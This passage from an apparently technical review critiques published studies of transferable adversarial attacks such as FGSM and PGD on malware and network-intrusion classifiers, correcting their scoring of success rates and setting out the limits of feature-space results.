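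Their formula counts files the forest got wrong before any attack as successes, so an attack that changed nothing would score 11.8%. At the smallest budget, where FGSM scored 18.9% and PGD 16.0%, most of the successes would have happened without an attack. The formula also counts harmless files that the forest flagged. FGSM was still more effective than PGD on malware alone. At a budget of 0.15, FGSM reduced the forest's recall from 89.3% to 47.5%, while PGD reduced it to 56.4%.

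Counting existing errors inflates both rates equally, so it can't explain why FGSM's rate was higher than PGD's. The size of the changes explains part of the difference. PGD can reverse direction between steps, and under the same L∞ limits its changes were about 21% smaller on average in L2 norm.

The published figures allow a rough correction. PGD's changes at a budget of 0.10 were as large as FGSM's would be at about 0.078, and FGSM's success there can be estimated from the neighbouring budgets. The table does this for four budgets, with success rates in per cent:

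| Budget | PGD | FGSM, same budget | FGSM, same size of change (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 27.8 | 32.1 | 30.3 |
| 0.10 | 36.2 | 45.4 | 39.7 |
| 0.15 | 43.7 | 52.9 | 47.8 |
| 0.20 | 45.2 | 52.7 | 52.9 |

More than half of FGSM's lead disappears at budgets of 0.10 and 0.15, but the lead remains at 0.20, so size isn't the whole explanation. Alevcan and colleagues suggest that PGD overfits to the surrogate, which is plausible, but they didn't test this separately. Another possibility is that FGSM crosses more of the forest's thresholds because it moves every feature by the full budget. Demontis and colleagues found this weakness on digits.

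The statistical test is weaker than its p-value of under 0.002 suggests, because the eight budgets it compares the attacks across all use the same test files, surrogate and forest. The result shows that FGSM was consistently ahead for this pair of models, but it is little evidence about other pairs. The study's transferability score, which peaks at about 0.80, adds no information. It should divide success on the target by success on the surrogate, but in the published table it equals success on the target divided by about 0.66 at every budget, for both attacks.

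Alevcan and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound because they did not turn the altered features back into files. Several of the 30 features are counts or yes-or-no flags, such as whether a file has a digital signature. Moving such a flag by 0.15 standard deviations produces a value that no file can have.

### An old finding on images

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had already reported the advantage of single-step attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). They tested transfer between four ImageNet networks with a budget of 16/255. Depending on the pair of networks, 47% to 59% of FGSM examples transferred, compared with 30% to 46% of examples from the basic iterative method. They also suggested overfitting to the surrogate as a possible reason.

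The scoring rule made a large difference there too. Those rates count only examples that had fooled the surrogate, and average about 54% for FGSM and 39% for the iterative method. When Kurakin and colleagues counted every error on the target, the averages were about 51% and 46%, so FGSM's lead shrank from 15 points to 5. FGSM fooled its own surrogate less often, and counting only its successes probably selects images that are easy to attack. Counting every error also includes images the target would have misclassified anyway, which narrows the gap between the two rates.

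Later image research made the finding less general. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that adding a random start to a single-step attack made its examples transfer much less well on ImageNet. *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes single-step attacks as only sometimes more transferable, and mentions several newer methods to help multi-step attacks transfer. The EMBER2018 result is best read as showing that a known image finding also held for one pair of malware models in feature space.

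### Transfer between intrusion detectors

In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) tested eight adversarial attacks on 15 intrusion detectors. The data were 6.3 million flow records, 81.8% of them normal traffic, from NF-UQ-NIDS, which combines several earlier datasets. Alatawi altered only records of malicious traffic and counted a success when a detector labelled one as normal, which is what an attacker needs to evade detection.

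All the adversarial examples came from one surrogate neural network, which was also one of the 15 detectors. The study can therefore compare transfer to the other 14 but can't show whether a different surrogate would have done better. The data was split randomly, not by time.

The strongest attacks were PGD, FGSM and DeepFool, with median success rates between 82% and 88%. FGSM had no clear lead over PGD, and PGD did slightly better against voting ensembles of detectors, at 98% versus 95%. The image finding that single-step attacks transfer better than iterative ones did not clearly repeat on this traffic.

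Alatawi gives two averages for success against the undefended detectors, 41% in the abstract and 56% in the results. The second agrees with the other published figures. The evaluation mixed 230,879 ordinary attack records with 205,224 altered ones, so if a detector catches a share r of the ordinary records and the attacks succeed at a rate s, its recall on the mixture is

$$\frac{230{,}879\,r + 205{,}224\,(1-s)}{436{,}103}$$

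The average recall was 87% on ordinary records and 67% on the mixture, which gives a success rate of about 56%. The same calculation gives approximate rates for individual detectors:

| Detector | Ordinary attack records missed | Altered attack records missed |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network used as surrogate | 8% | 82% |
| Random forest | 3% | 71% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 57% | 72% |
| Logistic regression | 22% | 45% |
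| Second neural network | 9% | 32% |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 2% | 25% |

Linear discriminant analysis missed most attacks even without alterations, so the last column alone does not show that it was as vulnerable to the alterations as the random forest. Model type was also a poor guide to vulnerability. The second neural network resisted adversarial examples from the first fairly well, and the random forest and LightGBM had very different results even though both are built from decision trees.

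Alatawi's best defence, a group of LightGBM models trained on adversarial examples, cut the attacks' average success rate to 3%. The test examples came from the same eight attacks and the same surrogate as the training examples, so this wasn't an adaptive test. A separate classifier was 97% accurate at telling which attack had produced an example, and it identified four of the eight almost perfectly. The attacks evidently leave distinctive marks, and the defence may have learned to recognise those marks rather than to resist evasion in general.

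None of the attacks had to keep the flows valid. Alatawi altered the rescaled flow statistics directly and describes the results as a feature-level analysis, not a test of packets that an attacker could send. The rates therefore measure how sensitive these models are to input changes, not how often a real intrusion would get through.

### Stating the limits of a result

Nassiri and colleagues attacked an ordinary decision-tree model and two tabular foundation models, which learn from many tables in advance and classify new rows using labelled examples supplied at the time of use. They counted only rows that the model had classified correctly before the attack, repeated each test five times, and reported results for random changes alongside those for the attack. On N-BaIoT, for example, their largest changes fooled the decision-tree model 64.7% of the time, compared with 26.1% for random changes.

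They let the attacker alter every feature and did not enforce network protocol rules. They disclose this both when they define the attacker and when they report the results, and write that the experiment "does not establish that every generated perturbation can be realized as valid network traffic". They also warn that their largest budgets may be unrealistic for some features. Raj and colleagues also disclose that their attacks stay in feature space, but add that an attacker could plausibly make changes of the size they tested, although their experiment provides no evidence for this.

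A properly limited claim can still be short. For the EMBER2018 experiment, it might read:

One random forest misclassified 11.8% of 1,195 unaltered Windows files, each reduced to 30 features. FGSM examples made on one neural network, with a budget of 0.15 standard deviations, raised the forest's error rate to 52.9% (±2.8 points). PGD examples raised it to 43.7% (±2.8 points), but PGD's changes were about a fifth smaller. The experiment did not turn the altered features back into programs, so it does not show how often working malware would evade this detector or any other.
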